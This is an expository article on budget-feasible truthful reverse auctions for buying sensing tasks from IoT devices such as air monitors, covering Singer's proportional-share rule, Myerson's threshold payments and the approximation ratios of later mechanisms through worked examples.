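# Budget-feasible truthful mechanisms for procuring tasks from self-interested IoT devices

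## Buying tasks from devices whose costs are private

A budget-feasible truthful mechanism is a reverse auction in which one buyer purchases services from many sellers, no seller gains by misstating its costs, and the total payments never exceed the buyer's fixed budget. A mechanism here is a set of rules that turns the participants' reports into a decision and a list of payments. The sellers are devices on the Internet of Things (IoT), such as air monitors, weather stations and phones, which can measure or compute something for a distant buyer. The buyer is a platform that publishes the tasks, runs the auction and pays the sellers. "Device" means the hardware together with whoever decides what to charge, which is either the owner or software acting for the owner.

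Computer scientists had already studied "frugal" auctions, which buy a fixed job as cheaply as possible, when Singer (2010), in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, introduced the problem of how much value a buyer can obtain when total payments are capped. Researchers in smartphone sensing began using auctions around the same time. Yang, Xue and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing to Smartphones* (2012), designed a truthful auction for phone users that had no budget and required only that the data be worth at least what the platform pays for it. Singh, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *A Budget Feasible Peer Graded Mechanism For IoT-Based Crowdsourcing*, made IoT devices the sellers and gave each task its own budget, while noting that their system would serve human workers equally well. More recently, *Online Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design with Predictions* (2025) lists sensor readings from phones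 and other devices among its applications, and *From Welfare to Utility* (2026) keeps the reported costs and the budget but changes the auction's objective.

### Air-quality readings from private sensors

Thousands of people and community groups host small monitors that measure fine particles in the air and upload the readings. The US government's AirNow Fire and Smoke Map includes nearly 17,000 sensors from outside the official network, according to *Experts and end users discuss best practices and obstacles*. PurpleAir makes many of these sensors. Its customers buy the monitor, pay for its electricity and internet connection, and share the data. The company charges people who download the data through its programming interface. When PurpleAir explained the charges in *API Points for Sensor Owners*, one owner replied: "Maybe I'll start charging you for MY data." Some networks do pay for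 data, such as WiHi, an example in *Are you a DePIN?* (2025), which rewards suppliers of weather-station data with a digital token.

Suppose a city has a fixed sum to spend on a month of readings. A device owner's cost has several parts, which differ widely in size. For a monitor plugged into the wall, electricity and data transfer cost less than a few cents a month, according to *Democratizing Access to Community Air Monitoring* by WV CAG, a West Virginia citizens' group that gives such sensors away. For a phone, battery charge and processing power matter more. Wear is also a cost, since PurpleAir monitors sell for $139 to $299, but only the extra wear counts, and selling the data adds none if the monitor would have run anyway.

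Loss of privacy is the private cost that an outsider can least estimate. A series of location-tagged readings can give away where a person lives and works. In *Incentives for Privacy Tradeoff in Community Sensing*, Singla and Krause (2013) treated loss of privacy as the entire private cost. They described an air-quality project to 650 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 487 were willing to take part. These workers then stated, on a scale from $1 to $500, what they would want for revealing their location at various levels of detail, from home address to country. The prices for revealing a zip code showed no correlation with how far a person travelled in a day. Daily travel determines how much ground a person's sensor covers, so a platform can estimate how useful someone is without learning what they will charge. No one actually sold any data, so the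 answers are better evidence that people's prices differ than of what a real sale would cost.

Lee and Hoh (2009), in *Sell Your Experiences*, an early proposal for paying phone users, pointed out that the lowest price a user would accept varies with the person, the type of data, the time and the place. Sellers' prices differ even where privacy plays no part. Singer and Mittal (2013), in *Pricing Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Markets*, asked 391 Mechanical Turk workers to name a price for the same small task, estimating the share of red in some pie charts. Their prices ranged up to a cap of 40 cents, with a mean of about 16 cents.

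### The model

The survey *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Liu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard model, in which a platform with a budget B buys tasks from n devices. Device i has a cost cᵢ, which only it knows, and submits a bid bᵢ, which may differ from cᵢ. The platform uses the bids to choose a set S of devices to hire and a payment pᵢ for each of them. A hired device has utility pᵢ − cᵢ, and a device that is not hired has utility zero because it receives no payment and bears no cost.

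The platform's valuation function V assigns a value V(S) to every set S of hired devices. The platform wants to maximize V(S) while keeping payments within the budget B, and it places no value on unspent money. The budget and the valuation are public, and only the costs are private. The basic model therefore assumes that the platform knows how useful each device will be and that a hired device does the work. Singh and colleagues drop the first assumption for IoT devices, whose quality may be hidden from the platform, as their costs are.

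An additive valuation, one of two kinds that recur throughout the subject, gives each device a fixed value regardless of which others are hired. If a monitor in the harbour is worth 6 and a monitor in the hills is worth 4, the pair is worth 10. Additive valuations suit sensors that measure unrelated things.

Under a submodular valuation, the value a device adds never increases as the platform hires more devices. For example, if a set of monitors is worth the number of city blocks it covers, a monitor covering 6 blocks and another covering 4, with 3 in common, are together worth 7. The second monitor is worth 4 alone but adds only 1 once the first is hired. This added value is its marginal contribution. Formally, V is submodular if V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ≥ V(T ∪ {i}) − V(T) whenever S is a subset of T and i is not in T. Additive valuations are the special case in which the two sides are always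 equal. Singla and Krause used a coverage valuation in their air-quality study, counting each zip code in Nevada once no matter how many recruited people passed through it.

### Requirements and a yardstick

A small example illustrates most of the definitions. A platform has $10 and can buy from four monitors. Each monitor is worth 1 to the platform, and their true costs are $2, $3, $5 and $8.

A mechanism is truthful if a device does at least as well by bidding its cost as by bidding anything else, whatever the other devices bid. Suppose that, before looking at the bid of the monitor whose cost is $3, the platform sets an offer of $4, and it hires the monitor at that price if the bid is $4 or less. The monitor earns $1 whether it bids $2, $3 or $4, and earns nothing if it bids $5. If its cost were $5 instead, bidding low enough to get the job would lose it $1, so it could not gain by lying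 in either case. The requirement is strong because a device can know its best bid without guessing what its rivals will bid.

Individual rationality means that no device loses money by bidding its true cost. If the monitor whose cost is $3 bids $3 and gets the job, it receives at least $3.

Budget feasibility requires that the payments add up to no more than B. Singer's problem differs from older ones because this limit applies to payments rather than costs. The three cheapest monitors cost exactly $10 in total, but if each receives $5, the platform owes $15. Standard truthful auctions can exceed the budget by far more. Singer illustrates this with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the textbook truthful auction. In the example, the budget is $100, and there are ten monitors that cost one cent each and an eleventh that costs $100, all equally useful. Under VCG, the platform hires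 the ten cheap monitors, whose costs total ten cents. To keep their bids truthful, it must pay each one the highest bid at which it would still have been hired, and each could have bid nearly $100 before the ten together exceeded the budget. The payments total almost $1,000, about ten times the budget.

The mechanism must also be computationally efficient, meaning that the time to find the hired set and the payments grows at most polynomially with the number of devices. Thirty devices form more than a billion possible sets, so comparing them all soon becomes impractical as devices are added, whereas sorting thirty bids is trivial. This requirement matters in practice on the IoT. *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (2025), on local energy trading between devices, mentions trading intervals of 5 to 60 seconds and processors with little memory.

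A mechanism can meet these conditions by hiring nobody, so it is also judged by how much value it delivers. The usual benchmark is the full-information optimum, which is the best value the platform could obtain if it knew all the costs and paid each device exactly its cost. In the example it is 3, from the monitors costing $2, $3 and $5. A mechanism that hires only two monitors there falls short by a factor of 3/2. A mechanism's approximation ratio is the worst such factor over all possible cases, so a ratio of 2 guarantees at least half of the optimum and a ratio of 1 would be perfect. Singer and Mittal call the full-information optimum "the most demanding benchmark possible". It is demanding because an honest device that always received exactly its cost would gain nothing from being honest.

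### Fixed prices and paying the bid

The simplest way to buy is to announce one price and hire devices that accept it until the money runs out. The scheme needs no bids. It is truthful in the sense that a device has nothing to misreport, it never forces a loss on anyone, and it keeps to the budget. Its weakness is the value it obtains when the platform has to guess the price. In the example, if a monitor accepts any price that at least covers its cost, the outcomes are these:

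| Price offered | Monitors willing | Monitors hired | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| $2 | 1 | 1 | $2 |
| $3 | 2 | 2 | $6 |
| $5 | 3 | 2 | $10 |
| $8 | 4 | 1 | $8 |

A buyer who offers every monitor the same price may set it too low, attracting too few monitors and leaving part of the budget unspent, or so high that the budget covers only one or two. Singla and Krause (2013), in *Truthful Incentives in Crowdsourcing Tasks using Regret Minimization Mechanisms*, list the obstacles to finding the right price: market surveys are expensive, the pool of workers keeps changing, buyers lack experience, and workers have an interest in not disclosing their costs. Using a single price does limited harm when all sellers are equally valuable, because the best one obtains at least half of the full-information optimum. Singla and Krause use this result to justify the best single price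 as their benchmark, but a buyer has to know the sellers' costs to pick it.

If the platform asks for bids to learn the devices' costs, takes the lowest bids until the budget is gone, and pays each device what it bid, a device can gain by overbidding. When all four monitors bid their costs, the platform hires three of them for exactly $10, which is the optimum, and no monitor makes a profit. If the $2 monitor bids $4 instead, the bids are $3, $4, $5 and $8. The first two total $7, and the third no longer fits the budget. The monitor that lied is still hired and gains $2, while the platform loses a third of its value. The other monitors also have a reason to overbid, but any that bids too high won't be hired, so each must guess what the others will bid.

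Singer and Mittal tested whether Mechanical Turk workers misstate their costs when they expect to profit by it. Workers could bid on the pie-chart task up to 15 times and were paid their bid whenever it was accepted, but they were not told the rule for acceptance. When every bid was accepted until a worker had earned $3, the average bid rose from round to round. When every bid was rejected, or compared with a random price, the average fell. Singer and Mittal took this as clear evidence of misstatement. Theory predicts the direction of the effect, but by the fourth round only 16 workers remained under the accepting rule and 10 under the rejecting one, so part of the change may come from which workers stayed. The cap on bids was also higher under the accepting rule (99 cents against 50), which makes the bid levels hard to compare.

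Repeated purchases, which are normal for sensor data, can make matters worse. Lee and Hoh considered a platform that buys a set number of readings each round from the lowest bidders and pays them their bids. Owners with high costs lose repeatedly and eventually leave. The remaining owners face less competition and raise their bids, so the platform's spending rises sharply. Lee and Hoh proposed giving each loser a credit that lowers its bid in later rounds for ranking only, without reducing its payment if it wins. In their evaluation, this kept the same number of participants for over 60 percent less than a fixed price with random selection, so paying bids can cost less than a fixed price set with poor information. The credit keeps competitors in the market, but winners still receive their bids, so a device that expects to win still gains by bidding above its cost.

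## Why a device gains nothing by misreporting its cost

Paying winning devices their bids gives them an incentive to overbid. The platform can remove this incentive by using a device's bid only to decide whether to hire it, and basing its payment on the other devices' bids.

Suppose a platform wants readings from any two of three monitors, whose costs are $8, $12 and $18. It hires the two lowest bidders and pays each $18, the lowest rejected bid. This is each winner's threshold payment, the highest bid with which it would still have been hired. The table covers every bid each monitor could make, except ties, when the other two bid their costs.

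| Monitor's true cost | Its bid | Hired? | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | below $18 | yes | $18 | $10 |
| $8 | above $18 | no | $0 | $0 |
| $12 | below $18 | yes | $18 | $6 |
| $12 | above $18 | no | $0 | $0 |
| $18 | above $12 | no | $0 | $0 |
| $18 | below $12 | yes | $12 | −$6 |

In the last row, the $18 monitor bids low enough to displace the $12 monitor. The lowest rejected bid is then $12, so the $18 monitor receives $12 for work that costs it $18.

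If the platform instead paid the same two monitors their bids, the $8 monitor could make a $9 profit by bidding $17, and the $12 monitor could make $5 with the same bid. If both guessed the third monitor's bid well, they would bid just under $18, and the platform would pay nearly $36, about what it pays under the threshold rule. An honest winner therefore earns as much from threshold payments as a well-informed monitor could earn by exaggerating its cost when the platform pays bids. The work costs the two monitors only $20 in total, so the platform pays an extra $16 to get honest bids.

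The $18 monitor could also bid $30 at no loss, and each winner would then receive $30. The monitor itself would gain nothing from this, but someone who owned both it and the $8 monitor would. Truthfulness means only that no device can increase its own profit by misreporting its own cost.

### Myerson's characterization

The rule in the example is monotone, meaning that a hired device stays hired if it lowers its bid. Singer relies throughout on a theorem that makes this property central. The theorem applies when each seller has a single private number, here its cost, and when sellers who are not hired receive nothing. A mechanism is then truthful if and only if:

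- its selection rule is monotone, and
- each hired device receives its threshold payment.

The threshold payment of device i is the bid above which it is no longer selected if the other devices' bids stay the same. It equals inf{cᵢ : i ∉ f(cᵢ, c₋ᵢ)}, where f is the selection rule and c₋ᵢ denotes those other bids.

The theorem is named after Roger Myerson, whose original result was about buyers. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) studied a seller with one object and several possible buyers, whose valuations come from known probability distributions. He required honesty to be each buyer's best choice on average, assuming the other buyers were honest too. Later researchers extended the result to sellers and to the stricter requirement that honesty be best whatever the others bid. Archer and Tardos, in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, proved a version for agents with a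 private cost per unit of work.

Nisan gives a short proof for buyers in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, and the version for sellers reverses the inequalities. If the rule is monotone and the other bids are fixed, a device with cost c has a threshold θ such that it wins with any bid below θ and loses with any bid above it. The device cannot change θ because θ depends only on the other bids.

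Suppose first that c is below θ. An honest bid wins and earns the device a profit of θ − c. Any other bid below θ, whether lower or higher than c, also wins and brings the same payment. A bid above θ loses, and the device forfeits the profit.

Now suppose c is above θ. A device that bids honestly does not win the job and earns zero. Any other bid of at least θ has the same result. A bid below θ wins the job, but the payment is less than the device's cost. If c equals θ, the device earns zero either way. Honesty is therefore always at least as good as any lie. An honest device also never loses money, so the mechanism is individually rational.

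Conversely, no other mechanism is truthful. If a platform discards very low bids because it suspects poor equipment, a device might win with a bid of $12 but lose with a bid of $8. If the device's cost is $12, the platform must pay it at least $12 for winning, or it would do better to bid $8 and lose. But if its cost is $8, it earns nothing by bidding honestly and at least $4 by bidding $12. No payment prevents both misreports, so the selection rule must be monotone.

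The payment must also be the same for every winning bid, or the device would choose the winning bid that pays most. The device has no reason to lie exactly when this payment, p, equals θ. If p were below θ, a device with a cost between p and θ would win with an honest bid but be paid less than its cost, so it would rather overbid and lose. If p were above θ, a device with a cost between θ and p would lose with an honest bid but could profit by underbidding to win.

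This last step assumes that costs can vary continuously. If all costs and bids were whole dollars and ties went against the device, the platform could pay $17.50 instead of $18 in the example without giving any device a reason to misreport its cost. Nisan notes that small adjustments of this kind are harmless when the private values are integers. They save the platform little when devices bid in cents.

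Some ordinary scheduling algorithms are not monotone. Archer and Tardos consider two machines of almost equal speed and a scheduler that gives each job in turn to the machine that would finish it sooner. With jobs of size 2, 1.1 and 1.1, the faster machine gets the first job and the slower one gets the other two, which add up to 2.2. The faster machine can get more work by pretending to be slower, so no payments can make this scheduler truthful.

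Archer and Tardos also derived a payment formula for the case in which a device may receive different amounts of work. If w(b) is the amount it receives when it bids b per unit, and w never increases with b, the payment is

p(b) = b·w(b) + ∫_b^∞ w(u) du.

The first term covers the reported cost, and the integral is the profit that removes the device's incentive to misreport. If the platform must hire a device fully or not at all, w is 1 for bids below θ and 0 for bids above it, so a hired device that bids b receives b + (θ − b) = θ, the threshold payment.

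### Mechanisms that use chance

Many budget-feasible mechanisms involve random choices. A randomized mechanism is universally truthful if it is truthful for every outcome of those choices, as when the platform picks at random between two truthful auctions. Truthfulness in expectation is weaker and requires only that a device maximize its average profit by reporting its true cost.

Suppose a platform tosses a coin to set a device's threshold at $5 or $10, and pays the device that threshold if it bids less. This is universally truthful because the device has no reason to lie under either threshold. A device with a cost of $3 always wins and receives $7.50 on average. The payment formula gives the same average, $3 + $2 + $2.50 = $7.50, where w(b) is the probability of winning with a bid of b, which is 1 up to $5 and one half between $5 and $10.

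A platform might prefer to pay $7.50 to any device that bids below $5, while still paying $10 to one that bids between $5 and $10 and wins the coin toss. The average payments are unchanged, so the scheme is truthful in expectation. A device with a cost of $3 makes a profit of $4.50 if it bids honestly, but an average of only $3.50 if it bids $7. However, if it learns before bidding that the coin has set the higher threshold, it can bid $7, receive $10 and make a profit of $7. Under the universally truthful version, knowing the result of the toss wouldn't help the device, because it would receive $10 whether it bid $3 or $7.

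According to Nisan, the stronger requirement matters when the random choices are not fully hidden from participants, or when participants care about risk as well as average profit. Archer and Tardos accepted the weaker requirement, while Bei, Chen and colleagues (2012) required the stronger one in *Budget Feasible Mechanism Design*. Their mechanism assigns each seller to a test group with probability one half. It never hires anyone in that group, but uses their bids to estimate how much value the budget could buy, and then sets a standard for the remaining sellers. Sellers in the test group cannot profit from lying because they cannot win, and the remaining sellers cannot affect the estimate.

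A budget limit can likewise apply in every case or only on average. *From Welfare to Utility* distinguishes a hard budget, which payments never exceed for any reported costs, from a soft budget, which limits only the expected total payment. A platform with a fixed sum to spend needs a hard budget. Using a soft budget requires a probability distribution for the costs.

### Why thresholds can break the budget

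Myerson's theorem suggests first finding a monotone rule that selects a valuable set of devices, then calculating the thresholds and paying each selected device its threshold. *Coverage, Matching, and Beyond* (2016) notes that in other auctions this separation lets designers concentrate on the selection rule without worrying about payments, but that a budget complicates matters.

Singer's example of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism showed how far threshold payments can exceed a budget, and a smaller example shows how to calculate them. A platform has a budget of $60 and can hire from ten equally useful devices, nine that cost $1 each and one that costs $60. It selects the largest set of devices whose bids total no more than $60, so it hires the nine $1 devices, whose costs total $9. This rule is monotone because a hired device that lowers its bid also lowers its set's total, and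 so stays hired.

The threshold of one cheap device is the highest bid at which the platform still hires it when the other bids stay fixed. The other eight devices use up $8, leaving $52. All nine fit if the device bids up to $52, and above that the platform hires only the other eight. Each of the nine must therefore receive $52, so the payments total $468, nearly eight times the budget.

VCG selects the outcome with the greatest total benefit to everyone involved, after subtracting the sellers' reported costs. It then pays each seller enough that its profit equals what its presence adds to that total, so the seller has an interest in reporting honestly. If the platform had to hire exactly nine of the ten devices, VCG would pick the nine cheapest and pay each of them the tenth bid, $60, for a total of $540, or nine times the budget. Singer observes more generally that VCG can overspend by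 a factor of n − 1, where n is the number of devices. Under the first rule, which lets the platform hire fewer than nine, the total payment is lower because each device's threshold is reduced by the other eight costs. As those costs approach zero, the total payment also approaches $540.

The platform can find the thresholds here by subtraction, and when it hires a fixed number k of the cheapest devices, every threshold is the next lowest bid. For more complicated rules, it can use binary search, the general method Singer mentions. It reruns the selection with one device's bid changed, sees whether the device still wins, and halves the range in which the threshold can lie. In the $60 example, a cheap device wins at $1 and loses at $60, so the platform tries $30.50 (a win), then $45.25 (a win), then about $52.63 (a loss). Thirteen trials locate the threshold to within a cent. The search works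 because a monotone rule has only one point at which a win turns into a loss. The platform must repeat the search for every winner, so the selection rule has to run quickly.

The platform cannot solve the problem by reducing the payments afterwards. Suppose it hired the same nine devices but split the $60 equally, paying each about $6.67. A device whose cost is $1 would still make a good profit. But if one of the nine had a cost of $20, the rule would still select it when it bid honestly, and it would lose more than $13. It would do better to bid $53 and lose the auction. The theorem rules out every such adjustment because fixing the selection rule also fixes the payments.

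Changing the selection rule, by contrast, can greatly change the payments. If the platform decided in advance to hire the eight cheapest devices instead of nine, the next lowest bid would be $1, and the platform would pay $8 in total instead of $540. Singer concludes that whether the platform stays within budget depends only on the selection rule. This makes the design problem circular, because the designer must know the payments to choose a rule, and the payments depend on the rule. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions*, give this as the reason that designers cannot choose the winners first and work out the payments later.

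Much of the literature therefore describes mechanisms by their selection rules and leaves the payments implicit. As *Simple and Efficient Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Monotone Submodular Valuations* (2017) explains, it is enough to prove that the selection rule is monotone and that its threshold payments never total more than the budget. A rule that hires a fixed number of devices is monotone, but its payments can exceed the budget. If two of the ten devices cost $60 instead of one, the eight cheapest would each be paid $60, for a total of $480. To hire many devices when bids are low without ever overspending, a rule has to hire fewer as bids rise. Singer's rule does this by comparing each device's bid with its share of the budget.

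## Keeping the payments within the budget

Under Singer's proportional-share rule, the platform hires as many devices as it can while requiring every hired device to bid no more than an equal share of the budget B. When all devices are equally valuable, the platform sorts the bids so that c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ and finds the largest k for which cₖ ≤ B/k. It hires the k lowest bidders and pays each of them min(B/k, cₖ₊₁), the smaller of an equal share of the budget and the lowest losing bid. If every device wins, each receives B/k.

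Suppose the budget is $60 and five monitors bid their true costs of $8, $12, $18, $19 and $25.

| Number hired (k) | Highest bid among them | Equal share (60/k) | Bid within the share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 | $60 | yes |
| 2 | $12 | $30 | yes |
| 3 | $18 | $20 | yes |
| 4 | $19 | $15 | no |
| 5 | $25 | $12 | no |

The platform hires three monitors. An equal share of the budget is $20 and the lowest losing bid is $19, so each winner receives $19, for a total of $57. The four cheapest monitors also cost $57 in total, so a platform that knew the costs could have hired four for the same money.

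The platform makes k payments of at most B/k each, so it never spends more than B. The rule is also monotone, because a winner that lowers its bid cannot push any of the k lowest bids above B/k. We still need to check that min(B/k, cₖ₊₁) is the threshold payment that truthfulness requires.

Suppose a winner raises its bid to x while the other bids stay the same. If x is at most B/k and at most cₖ₊₁, the same k devices still have the lowest bids, all within B/k, so the device still wins. If x exceeds cₖ₊₁, the device drops to position k + 1 or lower, where it can win only with a bid of at most B/(k + 1). It loses because cₖ₊₁ is already above that limit and x is higher still. If x exceeds B/k, the device ranks k-th at best, and it loses because winning from that position or lower requires a bid of at most B/k.

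The formula needs its second term, the lowest losing bid. Suppose the platform always paid the equal share of $20. The monitor whose cost is $19 loses if it bids honestly, but by bidding $17 it would displace the $18 monitor, receive $20 and make a profit of $1. Under the actual rule, it would receive only the lowest losing bid, now $18, for work that costs it $19.

Singer proved that the rule hires at least half as many devices as the full-information optimum. Suppose the optimum hires the ℓ cheapest devices, and let m be ℓ/2, rounded up. Positions m to ℓ contain at least m devices. Each costs at least cₘ, and together they cost at most B. Therefore cₘ ≤ B/m, and the rule hires at least m devices. In the example, the rule hires three monitors, one more than the proof guarantees. If there were only two monitors, costing $1 and $59, the optimum would hire both, but the rule would hire only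 the first because $59 is more than half the budget.

The proportional-share rule hires at least as many devices as any other rule in a class of deterministic mechanisms that Singer considered. These mechanisms ignore the devices' identities, and a winner that lowers its bid never causes another winner to lose. Suppose such a mechanism hired three monitors for $60 when one of them had bid $21. If the other two lowered their bids to the lowest of the three, all three would still win, so the $21 monitor's threshold would be at least $21. If that monitor then lowered its bid to match, the three would be indistinguishable, so each would have a threshold of at least $21 and the payments would total at least $63. Such a mechanism therefore cannot hire any device that bids more than an equal share of the budget, and the proportional-share rule hires as many devices as this condition allows.

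In *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing*, Anari, Goel and Nikzad (2014) describe the rule as a single falling price. In the example, all five monitors accept any price above $25, which would cost the platform more than $125. As the price falls, the $25 monitor drops out, leaving four that the platform still cannot afford. When the price reaches $19, another drops out, and the platform can pay the remaining three.

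### Devices of different value

With additive valuations, the platform applies the same idea to each unit of value. It sorts the devices by cost per unit of value, cᵢ/vᵢ, where vᵢ is the value of device i. It hires them in that order as long as cₖ/vₖ ≤ B/(v₁ + … + vₖ). Each device in the hired set S then receives

pᵢ = vᵢ · min(B/V(S), cₖ₊₁/vₖ₊₁),

where device k + 1 is the first one rejected. The values of the winners add up to V(S), so the payments add up to at most B.

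Suppose the monitors that cost $8, $12, $18, $19 and $25 are worth 4, 2, 6, 1 and 5 to the platform. Their costs per unit of value are $2, $6, $3, $19 and $5. The platform first hires the $8 monitor and then the $18 monitor. Together they are worth 10, so the $60 budget allows $6 per unit. Adding the $25 monitor would raise the value to 15 and reduce the share to $4 per unit, which is less than that monitor's cost of $5 per unit. The platform therefore stops at two monitors and pays them $5 per unit of value, or $20 and $30. The optimum would also include the $25 monitor, for a value of 15.

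The rule can fail badly when one device is worth far more than the others. Suppose one device has a value of 100 and costs $60, while another has a value of 1 and costs 10 cents. The platform hires the second device first because it costs less per unit of value. The two together are worth 101, so the $60 budget provides about 59.4 cents per unit, just short of the 60 cents per unit that the first device costs. The platform therefore rejects the first device and gets a value of 1, although it could have spent the whole budget on that device and gotten 100.

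The loss can be this large only when a single device is worth much more than everything the rule hires. The proof uses the fractional optimum, the best value the platform could obtain if it knew the costs and could buy part of a device's work for part of its cost. This is never lower than the full-information optimum, and it is much easier to compute because the platform buys in order of cost per unit of value until the money runs out. If the rule stops at device k + 1, that device and all later ones cost more than B/(V(S) + vₖ₊₁) per unit of value, so the whole budget would buy less than V(S) + vₖ₊₁ from them. Adding V(S), the value of the hired devices, shows that the fractional optimum is less than 2V(S) + vₖ₊₁. It is therefore less than 2V(S) + v*, where v* is the value of the most valuable device that costs no more than the budget.

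### Comparing the rule with the best single device

A combined scheme motivated by the bound runs the rule and then hires either its winners or the most valuable device alone, whichever is worth more. With threshold payments, this scheme can exceed the budget. Suppose B is $60, one device has a value of 10 and a cost of $20, and another has a value of 5 and a cost of $5. The proportional-share rule hires both and pays them $40 and $20. Under the combined scheme, the first device could bid $59 and still win, because the rule would then select only the second device, worth 5, and the platform would switch to the first. The first device wins at any bid up to $60, so its threshold is $60. The second still has a threshold of $20, and the platform owes $80. Singer notes that when devices' contributions overlap, the comparison can even make the selection rule non-monotone.

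Singer stated a ratio of 5 for an adjusted version of the proportional-share rule, though some later papers cite the ratio as 6. *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Chen, Gravin and Lu, 2010) improved it to 2 + √2, or about 3.41, by using a comparison that the most valuable device cannot influence. The platform sets that device aside and calculates the fractional optimum of the others. If (1 + √2)v*, where v* is the value of the device set aside, is at least as large as this optimum, the platform hires that device alone and pays it B. Otherwise it runs the proportional-share rule on all the devices, including the one it set aside. If any other device raises its bid, the fractional optimum can only fall, which favours the most valuable device. A winner that lowers its bid therefore still wins.

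The constant 1 + √2 gives the same guarantee in both cases. If the platform hires the most valuable device alone, the fractional optimum of the whole market is at most v* plus the fractional optimum of the others, and so at most (2 + √2)v*. If it runs the rule instead, (1 + √2)v* is less than the fractional optimum, which is less than 2V(S) + v*. So v* is less than √2·V(S), and the fractional optimum is less than (2 + √2)V(S).

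A second mechanism by Chen and colleagues avoids the comparison by choosing at random. With probability 1/3 it hires the most valuable device and pays it B, and with probability 2/3 it runs the proportional-share rule. The expected value is (v* + 2V(S))/3, which is more than a third of the fractional optimum, so the approximation ratio is 3. The mechanism is universally truthful because both options are truthful and no bid affects the random choice. With the devices worth 100 and 1, it obtains an average value of 34.

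### Stopping the price earlier

*Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations* (Gravin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reduced the ratios to 3 without randomness and 2 with it. Its mechanisms also lower a price per unit of value, and devices drop out when the price no longer covers their costs. The proportional-share mechanism stops lowering the price when the platform can afford every remaining device. The 2019 mechanisms stop sooner, when the platform can afford all the remaining devices except the most valuable one. The devices still in the market are then together worth more than half of the fractional optimum. At the final price, the platform can afford either the most valuable device or all the others, but not both.

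If one of these two options is worth at least twice as much as the other, the deterministic mechanism takes it. This secures at least two thirds of the remaining value, and therefore more than a third of the optimum. Otherwise, the platform first makes the most valuable device an offer, which is half the budget if the two options are worth the same. If the device accepts, the platform offers the rest of the budget to the other devices in proportion to their values. If it refuses, the platform hires all the others at the final price. A refusal shows that the most valuable device is expensive, which limits how much value even a fully informed platform could have bought, and the ratio remains 3.

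The randomized mechanism splits the budget at random. Suppose two equally valuable devices remain and the budget is $60. With probability 1/2, the platform offers the whole $60 to the second device. Otherwise it draws a price for the first device uniformly between $0 and $60 and offers the second the rest. If their costs are $20 and $40, the first device accepts with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The platform therefore hires one device on average, half the optimum of two. The offers always add up to $60, so the platform cannot overspend whichever devices accept.

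No universally truthful mechanism can achieve a ratio better than 2, and the best possible deterministic ratio is between 1 + √2 (about 2.41) and 3. De Keijzer, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Golden Tickets and Wooden Spoons for Budget-Feasible Mechanisms*, still give the best known ratios as 3 for deterministic mechanisms and 2 for randomized ones, and *Compensation Design* (2026) cites the randomized ratio as tight.

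De Keijzer and colleagues obtained better ratios by weakening truthfulness. They require only that no lie improve a device's best or worst possible outcome, taken over everything the other devices might bid. The deterministic ratio then falls to 2, and a randomized mechanism can come as close to 1 as desired if computing time is unlimited. In their mechanisms, whatever a device bids, it receives the whole budget for some set of rival bids and nothing for another. These cases are enough to meet the requirement, which leaves the platform more freedom in all the others. A device that can guess its rivals' bids may still profit from lying. De Keijzer and colleagues take no position on whether the weaker requirement suits real participants.

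### Large markets

A city that buys readings from thousands of monitors spends only a tiny part of its budget on each. In such a large market, a single valuable device is no longer a problem. If no device costs more than a fraction θ of the budget, the device at which the proportional-share rule stops accounts for less than a fraction θ of the combined value V(S) + vₖ₊₁. When θ is small, the bound on the fractional optimum is therefore close to 2V(S), and the rule by itself has a ratio close to 2.

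However large the market, the proportional-share rule cannot guarantee more than half the value that a platform could get if it knew the costs. Suppose the budget is $60 and there are sixty equally useful monitors, thirty of which cost nothing to run and thirty of which cost $2 each. A platform that knew the costs could hire all sixty. The proportional-share rule hires only the thirty free monitors and pays them $2 each, because splitting the budget among thirty-one would give each about $1.94, which is less than the next monitor's cost.

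Anari and colleagues improve on this by buying part of a device's work. Sensor readings suit the method because a platform can buy half a month of data. Suppose it buys a full month from each monitor that bids $0 and half a month from each that bids $2. Under the payment formula for devices that supply different amounts, every monitor receives $1. This covers half of the $2 cost for the monitors that bid $2, and it gives the monitors that bid $0 enough profit that they can't gain by bidding higher. The platform spends its $60 and obtains 45 monitor-months instead of 30.

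The best amounts to buy depend on the distribution of costs, which the platform does not know in advance. Anari and colleagues therefore looked for the single curve with the best guarantee across all distributions. Their mechanism buys a fraction f(x) = ln(e − x) of a device's work, where x is the device's cost per unit of value divided by a scale factor r. The fraction falls from 1 when x is 0 to 0 when x is e − 1, about 1.72. The platform buys more from each device and pays more when r is larger, so it starts with a very large r and reduces it until the payments equal the budget B.

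To see what this guarantees, choose the unit of money so that r = 1. The curve buys a fraction y from a device whose cost per unit of value is g(y) = e − eʸ, and it pays G(y) = ey − eʸ + 1 per unit of value. For any y and α between 0 and 1,

G(y) − α·g(y) ≤ e·(y − (1 − 1/e)α),

because the right side exceeds the left by (1 − α)(eʸ − 1), which is never negative. Let y be the fraction that the mechanism buys from a device and α the fraction that the optimum buys. Multiply the inequality by the device's value and add up over all devices. The G terms add up to the total payment, B. The terms in α·g(y) add up to no more than the cost of the optimum, which is at most B. The left side is therefore at least zero, so the mechanism obtains at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63 percent. In the form used for the other ratios, this is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

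Because r depends on all the bids, a device could influence it through its own bid. The platform therefore calculates a separate r for each device, as if that device had bid zero. A zero bid would bring the device a larger payment, so r has to be the same or lower to fit the budget, and the actual payments never exceed B. The loss of value is small when each device's cost is small relative to the budget. With equally valuable devices, the mechanism guarantees about 59 percent of the optimum if no device costs more than a twentieth of the budget, and about 61 percent if none costs more than a fortieth.

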